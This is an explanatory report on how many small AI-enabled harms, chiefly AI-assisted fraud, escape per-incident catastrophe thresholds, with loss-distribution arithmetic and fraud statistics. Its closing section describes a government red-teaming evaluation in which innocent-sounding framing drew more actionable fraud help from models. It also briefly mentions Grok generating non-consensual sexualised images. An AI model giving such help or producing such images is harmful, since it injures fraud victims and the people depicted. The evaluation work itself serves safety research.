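# Small AI harms that add up: accumulated fraud, intrusions and information damage below severity thresholds

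## What are diffuse aggregate harms, and which thresholds do they miss?

Suppose criminals use AI tools to carry out one million scams in a year, and each victim loses $2,000. The losses total $2 billion, but no single scam comes near the $1 billion in damage that counts as catastrophic under California's law on advanced AI, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). These figures are invented. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found many documented cases of AI-assisted fraud but little systematic data on how common or severe it is.

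Losses like these are a *diffuse aggregate harm*, a large total harm made of many small harms spread over many people, places or times. Fraud is the easiest example because its losses can be totaled in money, but minor break-ins to computer systems and a steady supply of unreliable text and images can also add up. Most rules written specifically for advanced AI deal with catastrophes, which they usually define by the deaths or damage in one event. A large diffuse harm can therefore fall outside those rules, even if ordinary criminal law applies to every scam in it.

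### Incidents, severity and thresholds

Much depends on what counts as one event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that writes common standards for governments, broadly defines an *AI incident* as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, people's rights, property, communities or the environment. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, count financial loss as harm to property, so each of the million scams is an incident. They chose the words "series of events" because smaller incidents can accumulate into a serious one. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, kept the definition as the basis of a shared reporting format. The definition therefore does not require regulators to consider scams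 one at a time, but lawmakers and companies narrow it when they add a numerical threshold.

*Severity* is how bad a harm is, and *risk* combines severity with probability. People use the same words for very different severities. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, "catastrophic" was the top level of a five-level scale and meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. The British government uses the word for events with more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

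A *per-incident threshold* is the level of deaths, injuries or damage that one event must reach before a rule or framework applies. An *aggregation rule* specifies when regulators or companies must count several small incidents as one. Under such a rule, the scams might cross the California line, depending on how they are grouped. If one gang ran all million scams, its total would be $2 billion. If 1,000 gangs ran 1,000 scams each and the rule grouped scams by gang, each gang's total would be $2 million, far below the line.

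Small harms may still fall below a high threshold when they are added together. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's description of severe harm as the death or injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Scammers who took $2,000 from each victim would need 100 million victims to reach even $200 billion.

The focus on single large events has a sensible basis. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's thinking, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should handle most risks by releasing a technology in stages, watching for problems and dealing with those that appear, a strategy they call "observe and mitigate". They argue that a harm needs precautions in advance if its first occurrence could significantly harm humanity. They leave the exact threshold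 open, but say that "any harm that happens regularly is not a severe harm". Their example is a self-driving car crash, since human drivers have fatal crashes all the time. By the same reasoning, no single scam is severe, even the millionth. This seems right about each crash and each scam, but it leaves open whether a year's worth of them is severe, and "observe and mitigate" works only if somebody is observing.

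### What developers' frameworks cover

A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy on how it tests for and limits the most severe risks of its strongest models. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In most of these policies, the company names a capability that would make severe harm much easier, such as the ability to help a novice produce a biological weapon, and tests new models for it. The company commits to adding extra safeguards to any model that has the capability, or to holding the model back until those safeguards are in place.

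Developers identify these capabilities by working backwards from imagined catastrophes. They divide their frameworks into domains such as biological weapons, cyber attack and loss of control because each needs its own tests and experts. Mass fraud can fall outside every domain because a scammer needs little more than fluent writing or a convincing voice, and the fraud may not lead to a catastrophe.

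The Frontier Model Forum lists four features that make a risk suitable for such a framework: the model makes things worse than existing tools do, the damage could be severe and widespread, there is a credible path to extreme harm, and the effects could be instantaneous or irreversible. Fraud fits the last feature poorly, because scams arrive one by one and banks can sometimes return the money. The first feature concerns *marginal risk*, the harm that a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. Criminals ran scams long before they had AI. If 700,000 of the million scams would have happened anyway, with the same losses, then AI added 300,000 scams and $600 million in losses. Attributing the whole $2 billion to AI would overstate its contribution more than threefold.

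Some developers also plan to justify their decisions with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. In the simplest kind that Shah and colleagues describe, the developer tests the model and argues that it can't do the dangerous thing at all. That may be true for a biological weapon, but the argument can't work for scam letters, because any model that can write a good business letter can write a fraudulent one. The developer would instead have to argue about how many such letters get written and how much they cost people.

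The term *systemic risk* has two meanings. In the EU AI Act, it is a legal term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, including risk that comes from their reach. Bengio and colleagues use it for risks that arise when AI changes how people behave and how organisations and societies work.

### How small harms build up

*Additive harm* is the simple case, in which the total is the sum of separate losses. An analyst can calculate that total, at least in money, by multiplying the number of events by the average loss. A million scams averaging $2,000 each cost victims $2 billion, regardless of the order in which they happen.

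In *erosive harm*, repeated small events weaken something shared, such as trust, so the total harm differs from the sum of its parts. Suppose fraudsters with cloned voices call so many people in one town that residents stop answering unknown numbers, and the hospital can no longer reach patients about their test results. The missed results are part of the harm, but they don't appear in any scam victim's losses. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) similarly argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that accumulation is more than a count of small failures. A claim can gain credibility through repetition, and the same events can have different consequences in a different order. A later correction can also undo earlier damage, so an erosive total may be smaller than the sum of its parts. Theirs is a position paper based on social media research, and they present these as mechanisms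 to investigate rather than proven effects of AI.

*Common-cause harm* consists of many small harms that come from the same flaw, tool or campaign. Thousands of people, acting separately, used the image generator of the chatbot Grok to make sexualised pictures of people, including minors, without their consent, at a peak rate of about 6,700 pictures an hour. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) used this case and nine others to test criteria for when an AI incident needs an international response. They judged that one picture might rate 2 or 3 on a five-level severity scale, and the whole pattern 4 or 5. However, the pattern reached only level 3 in any one category of harm when measured against the scale's numerical descriptions. It reached that level in several categories at once, but the scale offered no way to combine them. A common cause therefore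 gives a regulator good grounds for treating the pictures as one case, but it doesn't settle how severe that case is.

The labels can overlap because "common-cause" describes where the harms come from, while "additive" and "erosive" describe how the total relates to the parts. If thieves exploit one flaw in a banking app to rob 50,000 customers, the losses are both common-cause and additive. If the customers then stop using online banking, some of the harm is also erosive.

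### Why a harm stays below the threshold

A harm can stay below a threshold for four reasons, and a remedy for one may not address the others. The most obvious reason is that each event is small. Counting related events together can solve this if somebody has records of them and a reason to connect them.

Other harm is slow and may have no events to count. Gomez and colleagues call this a standing condition: low-level harm across a large population, with no clear beginning or end. They cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for conditions such as psychosis and mania. Users can have these problems before they start using ChatGPT, so the estimate doesn't measure how many people it has harmed. Li and colleagues make a similar point about isolation, which an assistant may contribute to, which may lead a person to use the assistant,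 or both. But if even part of the harm is real, regulators whose rules are about events must either treat the condition as a permanent emergency, which people would soon ignore, or leave it out of their rules.

Harm can look minor once a bank refunds a customer or a company restores its files from a backup, so frameworks that prioritize irreversible damage will tend to miss it. But a refund only moves the loss from the customer to the bank, and the total is still $2 billion. Repair can also be partial. Gomez and colleagues distinguish between restoring a technical system and restoring society. In the town with the cloned voices, the phone company might block every fraudulent caller within a week while residents went on ignoring the phone for years.

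A harm may also stay below a threshold because nobody can trace it to one model. A scammer might write messages with one company's model and clone a voice with another's, so neither model did the damage alone. The first version of Anthropic's safety framework, from 2023, defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation "directly caused by an AI model" that would not have happened without it. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, objected that several models, each below the threshold, might exceed it together.

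The same thing can happen over time when developers measure marginal risk against what is already on the market. Suppose ten models are released one after another and each adds $60 million a year in fraud. Each increase looks small compared with the models before it, but together they add $600 million a year. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep" and regards the choice of baseline as an open problem. Shah and colleagues set aside a wider class of "structural" harms, which no change to one person's behaviour or one AI system would have prevented. They don't dispute that these harms matter, but argue that a developer can do little about them alone because they often call for new norms or institutions.

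### Serious totals and slow catastrophes

Diffuse aggregate harms can matter without leading to catastrophe. Some writers worry about *accumulative risk*, which builds through repeated events and their interaction rather than through one decisive event, and *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) extends the idea to threats to humanity's survival. But scammers could take $2 billion a year for thirty years, $60 billion in all, without bringing any country nearer to collapse. Perset and Aranda reserve the term "AI disaster" for a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. A country can have good reason to reduce its fraud losses even if it can cope with them.

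Bank records and victim surveys could establish the $60 billion. To show that a society was on its way to breakdown, a researcher would need evidence that the losses were making one another worse or gradually weakening an institution that people can't do without.

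## When do many small harms outweigh a few large ones?

A million scams at $2,000 each cost as much as two disasters at $1 billion each, but a per-incident threshold covers only the few largest events, the *tail* of the loss distribution. How much harm it misses depends on how much of the total comes from smaller events.

### The share of losses above a threshold

Many kinds of loss roughly follow a *Pareto distribution*, in which each tenfold increase in size makes events rarer by the same factor. If the smallest loss is m, the probability that an event costs more than x is (m/x)^α, so that factor is 10^α. A lower exponent α (alpha) means a heavier tail, in which large losses are less rare relative to small ones. If α is 1.5, losses above $1 million are about 32 times rarer than losses above $100,000. If α is 1.1, they are only about 13 times rarer.

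As long as α is above 1, the average loss is αm/(α−1). Events larger than a threshold T contribute αm^α T^(1−α)/(α−1) to that average. Dividing this contribution by the average gives the share of all losses that comes from events above the threshold:

share = (T/m)^(1−α)

Suppose the smallest loss is $500 and the threshold is $1 billion, so T/m is 2 million.

| α | Average loss | Events above $1 billion | Share of all losses from those events |
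|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $1,500 | 1 in 2.8 billion | 0.07% |
| 1.1 | $5,500 | 1 in 8.5 million | 23% |
| 1.05 | $10,500 | 1 in 4.1 million | 48% |

At an α of 1.5 the threshold misses nearly all the harm, and at 1.05 it misses about half. Because small differences in α matter so much, nobody can tell whether a threshold misses most of the harm without measuring the tail. Wealth has a similarly heavy tail. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* uses an exponent equivalent to an α of 1.1 to calculate that the richer half of a population owns about 94% of the wealth.

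The shares in the table are long-run averages. With a million events a year and an α of 1.1, an event above $1 billion would happen about once every 8.5 years and cost $11 billion on average. In most years no event would reach the threshold, but smaller events would together cost more than $4 billion a year.

The formula also sets no upper limit on losses, so it allows scams that cost more than the world economy. At an α of 1.05, events above $1 billion account for 48% of total losses, and 38 of those 48 percentage points come from events above $100 billion. If no event can cost more than $100 billion, the share from events above $1 billion drops to 16%.

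### When α is 1 or less

When α is exactly 1, events ten times as large are ten times as rare. Losses between $1 million and $10 million then add as much to the total as losses between $10 million and $100 million, and each higher tenfold band adds the same amount again, without limit. The average loss is infinite, as Chen and Wang (2024) explain in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, and the share formula stops working because there is no finite total to divide. When α is below 1, each tenfold band adds more than the band below it, and the largest events dominate.

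Real losses can't be infinite, since there is only so much money to lose, but Chen and Wang argue that models with an infinite average can still fit the data better than models with a finite one. In practice, an infinite average means that the average of observed losses never settles, because sooner or later a new giant event pulls it up. Maillart and Sornette showed in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (2008) that the total then grows with time to the power 1/α. At an α of 0.7, doubling the period multiplies the total by about 2.7, even if events arrive no faster. According to *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2015), the largest single event should then be about 0.43 times as large as all the others combined.

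With an α of 0.7, a smallest loss of $500 and a ceiling of $100 billion, events above $1 billion cause about 75% of the losses, so a regulator who looked only at those events would cover most of the harm. With the same ceiling, events above and below $1 billion cause equal losses when α rises to about 0.87. Without a ceiling, this happens when α is about 1.05.

### Estimates for fraud and cyber losses

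Analysts often estimate α from the largest few percent of losses. They divide each of these losses by the smallest of them, average the natural logarithms of the results, and divide 1 by that average. The estimate can change considerably with the number of losses they include.

The French police have unusually good data on ordinary fraud. In *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022) analysed cybercrime complaints that people and companies filed with the Gendarmerie between July 2015 and April 2019. They estimated an α of 1.23 (range 1.21 to 1.26) for 53,260 fraud complaints. With that α, a $500 minimum and a $1 billion threshold, the formula puts about 4% of the harm above the threshold, so frauds below it would cause nearly all the harm.

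That narrow range is misleading, though, because it reflects only how much the estimate moved when the researchers left out a tenth of the data at a time. Changing the method moved it much further. On the full set of nearly 61,000 complaints, their methods gave values of α from about 1.02 to 1.61, which produce shares of 75% and 0.01% in the formula. Dacorogna and colleagues concluded that the average loss is most probably finite, but one of their checks gave a range for α that extends slightly below 1. The percentages show how sensitive the answer is to α. They are not estimates of French fraud, because the researchers fitted the tail only to losses above about €9,000.

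Studies of data breaches find much heavier tails. Maillart and Sornette examined 956 thefts and leaks of personal data between 2000 and 2008 and estimated an α of 0.7 ± 0.1 for breaches of more than about 70,000 records. Wheatley and colleagues used a larger dataset and found that α fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015. Breaches of more than 50,000 records were under 10% of the events but accounted for over 99% of the stolen records. Wheatley and colleagues also detected a maximum breach size of about 200 million records, which keeps the average finite.

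Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, disagreed with Wheatley and colleagues about both the distribution of breach sizes and the trend. They found that the sizes of 2,253 American breaches fitted a *log-normal distribution*, whose tail eventually thins out faster than a power law's, and did not fit a power law. They also found no growth in breach size over a decade. The disagreement about the distribution may be smaller than it looks, because Wheatley and colleagues modelled only large breaches, and the largest breaches in the 2016 paper's dataset deviated from the log-normal curve.

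Some estimates of the tail index for financial losses are as low as those for stolen records. Chen and Wang cite published values of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses and 0.65 for detected fraud in firms. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) found that the tail varied widely by incident type and that losses from some types were consistent with an infinite average.

Police complaints may have a lighter tail partly because of who reports what. Maillart and Sornette point out that even the best breach database lacked the small thefts from millions of infected home computers. Including those thefts wouldn't change α among the large breaches, but it would reduce their share of the total. A figure such as 99% of records therefore overstates the large breaches' share of all stolen records.

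The definition of an event matters too. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to group cyber insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 by shared cause, and found more than 150 events with at least two victims. Measuring size by number of victims, it estimated that events ten times as large were only 5.5 times as rare (α = 0.74). A log-normal distribution fitted about equally well. It also estimated that an event 100 times as large as the biggest in the data would happen once in 206 years on average, but with a standard deviation of 621 years, this figure is very uncertain.

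How losses are grouped into events also determines how they are added up. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused an estimated $1.7 billion in losses, which an analyst can count as one event above $1 billion or as many business losses far below it. Grouping by cause makes the tail of the loss distribution heavier and brings more harm with a common cause above the threshold. It doesn't combine scams run by thousands of unconnected criminals. The French complaints are the closest evidence on those scams, and they suggest that small events do most of the damage, though they come from one country and predate today's AI tools.

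### Rose's prevention paradox

The same problem arises in medicine. In the 1980s the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out that many people at small risk may produce more cases of a disease than a few people at high risk. In his example, the risk of Down's syndrome was 0.7 per 1,000 births for mothers under 30 and 13.1 per 1,000 for mothers aged 40 to 44, almost 19 times as high. But mothers under 30 had 78% of all births and 51% of the babies with Down's syndrome, while mothers aged 40 and over had 1% of the births and 13% of the cases. A programme for only these older mothers would have missed most of the cases.

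This arithmetic leads to the *prevention paradox*, in which a measure that greatly benefits a population may offer little to each person who takes part. Rose calculated from American heart data that lowering everyone's blood pressure by 10 mm Hg would correspond to about a 30% reduction in deaths attributable to blood pressure. But most people would have been fine anyway, at least for many years, so they had little reason to take part. Similarly, a bank that delays every unusual payment by an hour might prevent a lot of fraud, but nearly all the customers who wait would not have lost anything without the delay.

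Rose also saw that small drawbacks add up, just as small risks do. In one large trial, a cholesterol-lowering drug seemed to kill more people than it saved, although its fatal complications affected only about 1 in 1,000 patients a year. By the same logic, a safeguard that slightly inconveniences a billion users needs a large benefit to justify it.

The comparison with fraud is imperfect because Rose was counting cases of the same condition, whereas financial losses range from a few dollars to billions. The number of victims can therefore show that a problem is widespread, but not that small losses make up most of the money lost. Comparing total losses is also not enough to decide whom to protect first, since a small loss can ruin someone who has no savings. *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine* describes a possible conflict between doing the most good and protecting the most vulnerable.

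### Where simple addition fails

Multiplying the number of events by the average loss gives the right expected total even when events are correlated, but correlation changes the spread around that total. Suppose each of 10,000 companies has a 1% chance per year of a break-in that costs $150,000. The expected total is $15 million a year. If the break-ins are independent, the total will be between about $12 million and $18 million in most years. If all the companies depend on one program and a single flaw exposes them all, losses will be zero in 99 years out of 100 and $1.5 billion in the other. The expected total is the same in both cases, but only the shared flaw could push losses past a $1 billion threshold.

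Breaches seem to cluster. Edwards and colleagues found that the number reported per day varied more than it would if breaches happened independently at a constant rate. This doesn't prove that one breach leads to another or that they share a cause. The variation could also arise because criminal groups work at different rates, or because companies save their announcements for Fridays, when fewer people are paying attention.

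*Saturation* makes total harm smaller than simple addition would give. A thief can't empty the same bank account twice, and a second leak of the same home address may add little harm. Wheatley and colleagues expected the number of breached records to grow from two billion to four billion within five years. That would exceed the number of people using the internet, so many of the records would have to concern the same people. People also limit damage by reacting to danger. Henderson and colleagues describe how companies did this by shutting down their computers as news spread of NotPetya, a destructive cyberattack. They also cite evidence that the loss per record falls as breaches get larger.

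Repeated data thefts can also do more harm together than they would separately. Wheatley and colleagues describe a "cumulative erosion of privacy" as stolen data builds up in criminals' hands. A date of birth from one breach may be harmless until someone combines it with a bank account number from another. Adding up the immediate losses from each breach would leave out the harm from combining the data.

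Some erosive harms may have a *tipping point*, where a small increase causes a sudden change. Suppose that in the town where cloned voices make residents wary of unknown numbers, people keep answering until 10% of calls are fraudulent, and then nearly all of them stop. A rise from 2% to 7% would do little to the hospital's ability to reach its patients, but a rise from 7% to 12% would nearly end it. An average harm per fraudulent call would be too high for the early calls and far too low for the call that brings the share to 10%.

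Prevention is also worth more when it brings harm back below a tipping point. Cutting fraudulent calls from 20% to 15% would not get residents to answer their phones again, while cutting them from 12% to 7% might, unless residents had lost the habit. These numbers are invented, and the steady accumulation of stolen data is not evidence of a tipping point. To show that one exists, researchers would need to measure trust and behaviour before and after the change, not just count fraudulent calls.

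### Why regulators may give disasters extra weight

A regulator might reasonably worry more about disasters even knowing that small events cause most of the harm. Engineers in the nuclear and chemical industries show this choice with *societal-risk curves*, also called F–N curves, which plot F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people, against N. Both axes are logarithmic, so a Pareto tail appears as a straight line with a slope of −α. Regulators can draw a limit on the chart and ask operators to stay below it.

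A limit with a slope of −1 allows accidents that kill 100 or more people one-tenth as often as accidents that kill 10 or more, which is roughly neutral between small and large accidents. A steeper limit reflects aversion to large ones. The traditional Dutch guideline for chemical plants has a slope of −2. It allows accidents that kill at least 10 people at most once in 100,000 years, and accidents that kill at least 100 at most once in 10 million years. The larger accidents must be a hundred times as rare, so the guideline allows only about a tenth as many expected deaths from them.

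American nuclear rules are also stricter about the worse outcome. According to Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, operators must keep the risk of reactor core damage below 1 in 10,000 per year and the risk of a large radioactive release below 1 in a million. A large release could easily do more than 100 times as much harm as core damage that stays inside the building. If so, multiplying probability by harm is enough to justify the 100-fold difference between the limits, and the rules may not reflect the same aversion to disasters.

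There are good reasons for some extra aversion to disasters. A disaster can fill every hospital at once or bankrupt the insurers meant to cover it, while hospitals and insurers could cope with the same losses spread over decades. Estimates for the rarest events are also the least reliable, so a stricter limit provides a margin for error. The argument against this aversion is that a death in a small accident is as bad as a death in a disaster. If preventing one death in a disaster costs as much as preventing five deaths in ordinary accidents, a regulator who spends the money on preventing the disaster lets four more people die.

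Even a mild aversion to large losses has large effects. Suppose a regulator weights each loss by its size to the power 1.2 instead of adding the dollars. One $2 billion disaster then counts as much as 16 million scams of $2,000 each, which would cost $32 billion. The regulator cannot establish from loss data that 1.2 is the right exponent. More generally, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) write in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that whoever sets a risk limit must decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of prevention should count and what to do about uncertainty.

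A per-incident threshold used alone is far more extreme than any of these weightings, because it gives no weight to losses below the line, however many there are. Nuclear regulators set limits on the risk to individuals as well as on disasters. Koessler and colleagues report that Britain treats a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per year as unacceptable, even if the plant would never kill more than one person at a time.

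## How much harm does AI-assisted fraud do in total, and how much of it is due to AI?

In 2025 the FBI received 22,364 complaints of internet crime that mentioned AI, with total losses of $893 million. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (April 2026) was the first to count them. Even if a regulator treated the whole year's complaints as one event, the losses would fall just short of California's $1 billion threshold.

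The harm that AI causes could be much larger or much smaller than $893 million. The figure leaves out losses that victims didn't report, and it includes money that scammers would have stolen without AI.

### Complaints that mention AI

The FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" if it refers to AI. The label doesn't require evidence that the criminal used AI, and it isn't limited to fraud: 1,764 of the labeled complaints concerned extortion and 763 concerned harassment or stalking. Labeled complaints accounted for 2.2% of the about one million complaints the FBI received in 2025, and 4.3% of the $20.9 billion in losses.

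Complaints that mentioned AI had an average loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for other complaints. Most of the difference comes from the mix of crimes, so it doesn't show that AI makes a scam twice as costly. Investment scams, in which victims put money into a fake fund or trading platform, cost far more per victim than most other crimes. They made up 19% of the complaints that mentioned AI and only 7% of the others.

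| Average loss per complaint | Mentions AI | Doesn't mention AI |
|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | $145,000 | $117,000 |
| All other crimes | $14,500 | $13,000 |
| Total | $39,900 | $20,300 |

The gap is 24% among investment scams and 11% among all other crimes. AI could explain these smaller gaps, but people who lose more may also write fuller complaints, which would make them more likely to mention AI.

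Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the $893 million. Romance scams that mentioned AI cost victims $19 million. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, sometimes with a cloned voice.

### Scams that nobody reports

Many victims never complain to the government. To reach them, the polling company Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance, an anti-fraud group, surveyed 5,173 American adults in January and February 2026. In *United States of Scams* (2026), Gallup estimated that scammers tricked about 15 million adults out of $68 billion in 2025.

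Gallup got this total by multiplying the 5.8% of adults who said a scammer had deceived them personally by the 267 million adults in the country and an average loss of $4,371. Gallup also published a higher average, $5,578, which includes scams against other people in the respondent's household. It left those scams out of the national total because it was scaling up from individual adults rather than households.

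Most victims lost far less than either average. In *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health*, Ash (2026) reported for Gallup that the median loss was $500 and that 56% of the scams took $500 or less. A few large losses pull up the average and make the total very uncertain. Gallup's 95% confidence interval for the total runs from $33 billion to $114 billion.

Only about 300 people in the sample were personal victims. One more victim with a $300,000 loss would have raised the average loss per victim by about $1,000 and the estimated national total by about $15 billion. A survey of this size could miss such victims because they are rare. The FBI received 18,589 complaints of cryptocurrency-related losses above $100,000, or about one for every 14,000 adults. Even if only a fifth of these victims complained, a sample of 5,173 adults would contain about two of them.

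Gallup asked only about each household's most costly scam and didn't count children's losses, so the true total may be higher. But it also counted money that victims later recovered, which raises the estimate. Victims recovered at least some of their money in about a third of the scams.

Gallup also asked whether the scam had included AI or a deepfake (fake audio or video of a person), and 12% of respondents from affected households said yes. If the same share holds for all 15 million victims, about 1.8 million of them encountered AI in a scam. Gallup measured AI's share of scams, not of losses, so we can't conclude that AI scams took 12% of the money, about $8 billion.

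The 12% is hard to reconcile with the FBI's count. Gallup found that victims reported 7% of scams to federal law enforcement. At that rate, 1.8 million victims would file about 127,000 reports, more than five times the number of complaints that the FBI labelled. Some reports go to other federal offices, and victims may report scams involving AI at a different rate. But the most likely reason is that Gallup asked every victim about AI, while the FBI's label depends on whether a complaint mentions it. Neither method can detect AI that the victim didn't notice.

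Scams cause harm beyond the money lost. In Gallup's survey, 46% of people in affected households said the scam had caused at least moderate financial hardship, and 73% said it had harmed their mental health or wellbeing. Gallup also interviewed 20 people from these households. One woman who had lost money through a fake advertisement found the jewellery she wanted on another site but was afraid to buy it there. Twenty interviews can't show how common this reaction is, but if many people share it, honest sellers lose business too, which would be an erosive harm.

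### Why the totals differ so much

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, collects fraud reports from the public and from other organisations. In its testimony to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), it counted 3 million reports and $15.9 billion in losses for 2025. Adding its total to the FBI's would count some reports twice, because the FBI sends complaints to the FTC's database. The FBI's total also includes crimes against companies, such as $3 billion in losses from fraudulent business emails.

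Both agencies know that some fraud goes unreported. The FTC estimated that, with unreported losses included, fraud might have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, made a similar adjustment to the FBI's figures in *The Scam Economy* (2026). In a 2017 government survey, about 14% of fraud victims had reported the crime to law enforcement, so the federation multiplied the FBI's total by 7.1 and got $148.2 billion. The same calculation turns the $893 million into $6.3 billion. In its press release, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), the federation wrote that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion", but the $148.2 billion already includes that amount.

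| Estimate | Year | What it covers | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, AI label | 2025 | Complaints that mention AI | $0.9 billion |
| FTC, reports | 2025 | Fraud against consumers | $15.9 billion |
| FBI, all complaints | 2025 | Internet crime against people and companies | $20.9 billion |
| Gallup | 2025 | Scams against adults, including unreported ones | $68 billion |
| Consumer Federation of America | 2025 | The FBI's total multiplied by 7.1 | $148.2 billion |
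| FTC, high estimate | 2024 | Fraud against consumers, including unreported losses | $195.9 billion |

A single multiplier gives the wrong total if victims report large losses more often than small ones, and Gallup found that they do. Victims reported 3% of scams under $125 to federal authorities, 11% of scams between $125 and $1,999, and 20% of larger ones. Suppose 900 people lose $500 each and 100 people lose $50,000 each, for a total of $5.45 million. At Gallup's rates, 119 of them would report losses totaling $1.05 million. Dividing that amount by the 11.9% of victims who reported would give an estimate of $8.8 million, which is 62% too high.

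The federation's multiplier of 7.1 could also be too low. The 14% reporting rate behind it covers reports to any law enforcement agency, and the FBI's complaint centre receives only some of those. The federation calls 7.1 conservative because some studies have found reporting rates of 4% to 5%, which would imply a multiplier of 20 to 25.

Most of the money lost to fraud may come from a small minority of scams, though each is far below a $1 billion threshold. In *Protecting Older Consumers*, the FTC (2025) found that losses above $100,000 made up 5% of the loss reports from people aged 60 and over in 2024, but 68% of the money. This age group reported losing $2.4 billion in total. The FTC estimated their true losses at $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion, depending on its assumptions about underreporting, and warned that little is known about how often people report high losses.

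Nobody is responsible for producing a single total. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Government-wide Strategy Expeditiously Needed to Counter Scams* (2026) that at least 13 agencies work against scams, largely independently.

### What victims would have lost anyway

Even a complete count of scams that involved AI wouldn't show how much harm AI added, because nobody can observe what the victims would have lost without AI.

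AI may not have caused all of the $893 million in losses in the complaints. A criminal who uses AI to polish a message might have got the same money with a clumsier one. Scammers also compete for the same savings, so a victim who escapes an AI-written scam may lose the money to another gang. The $893 million is therefore not necessarily a minimum for the losses due to AI, although the cybersecurity news site SecureWorld (2026) called it "a floor, not a ceiling".

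Some complaints may mention AI even though the criminal never used it. The FTC has taken action against companies that made false claims about their AI products, including claims that the products would help customers make money. A person who invests in a fake "AI trading system" has good reason to mention AI in a complaint, even if the fraudsters didn't use any. Victims may also wrongly suspect that AI was used.

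The true figure could also be higher than $893 million. Most victims don't report to the FBI, and many who do can't tell whether a model wrote the messages they received. Criminals can use AI in ways victims never see, such as to gather information about their targets.

According to the FBI, investment scams cost more than $8 billion overall, compared with $632 million for those where AI was mentioned. The FBI took this gap to show that many victims don't realise how far AI is involved, but the gap would look the same if most investment scams used no AI at all.

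The FBI's figures are consistent with estimates of AI's contribution that differ almost tenfold, as two hypothetical cases show. If victims would have lost 80% of the $893 million without AI, and AI had no effect on other scams, then AI caused $179 million in reported losses. But if AI increased losses from all investment scams by 25%, it caused $1.7 billion of the $8.6 billion that victims reported.

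The growth in fraud losses doesn't show how much of the harm is due to AI either. Losses reported to the FBI rose about 145% in two years, from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022. ChatGPT can't explain much of that rise, because OpenAI released it at the end of November 2022. Losses then grew more slowly, roughly doubling to $20.9 billion over the next three years. AI may still have contributed, since losses might have levelled off without it, but an analyst can't attribute the whole increase since 2022 to AI.

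Many of the same losses also fall under other labels. Cryptocurrency featured in $659 million of the $893 million in AI losses, or about 74%. One analyst could use the FBI's report to blame cryptocurrency for those losses, and another could use it to blame AI. Adding their totals would count most of the AI losses twice.

### Tests of how much AI helps scammers

Total fraud losses equal the number of attempts times the share that succeed times the average loss per success. AI could change any of the three. Researchers have mostly studied how useful a model's answers are and how well its messages deceive people, which mainly affect the success rate.

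The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, examined romance scams, identity theft and CEO impersonation, in which a fraudster poses as an executive to trick employees into sending money or sensitive information. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) wrote versions of each crime in which the criminal was a person without technical skills, a person with them, or an organised group. They then gave each model a fixed series of 12 requests, two for each of six stages from planning to reaching more victims. Some series stated a criminal purpose openly and others gave an innocent one.

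The researchers ran 20,088 evaluations on 14 models. Another model graded the answers on two six-level scales that law enforcement and policy experts helped write. *Actionability* measured how directly a criminal could use the answer. *Information access* measured how far the answer went beyond what experts thought a web search would provide. Level 2 meant generic information or the equivalent of a basic search, and level 4 meant ready-to-use material or detailed guidance.

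Of the answers, 88.5% scored 2 or lower on actionability, and 5.6% scored 4 or higher. On information access, 67.5% scored 2 or lower and 7.5% scored 4 or higher. An innocent-sounding purpose raised the average scores by 0.86 and 1.20 levels. The choice of model strongly affected actionability, while the criminal's technical skill made little difference. Newer and larger models were not consistently more helpful.

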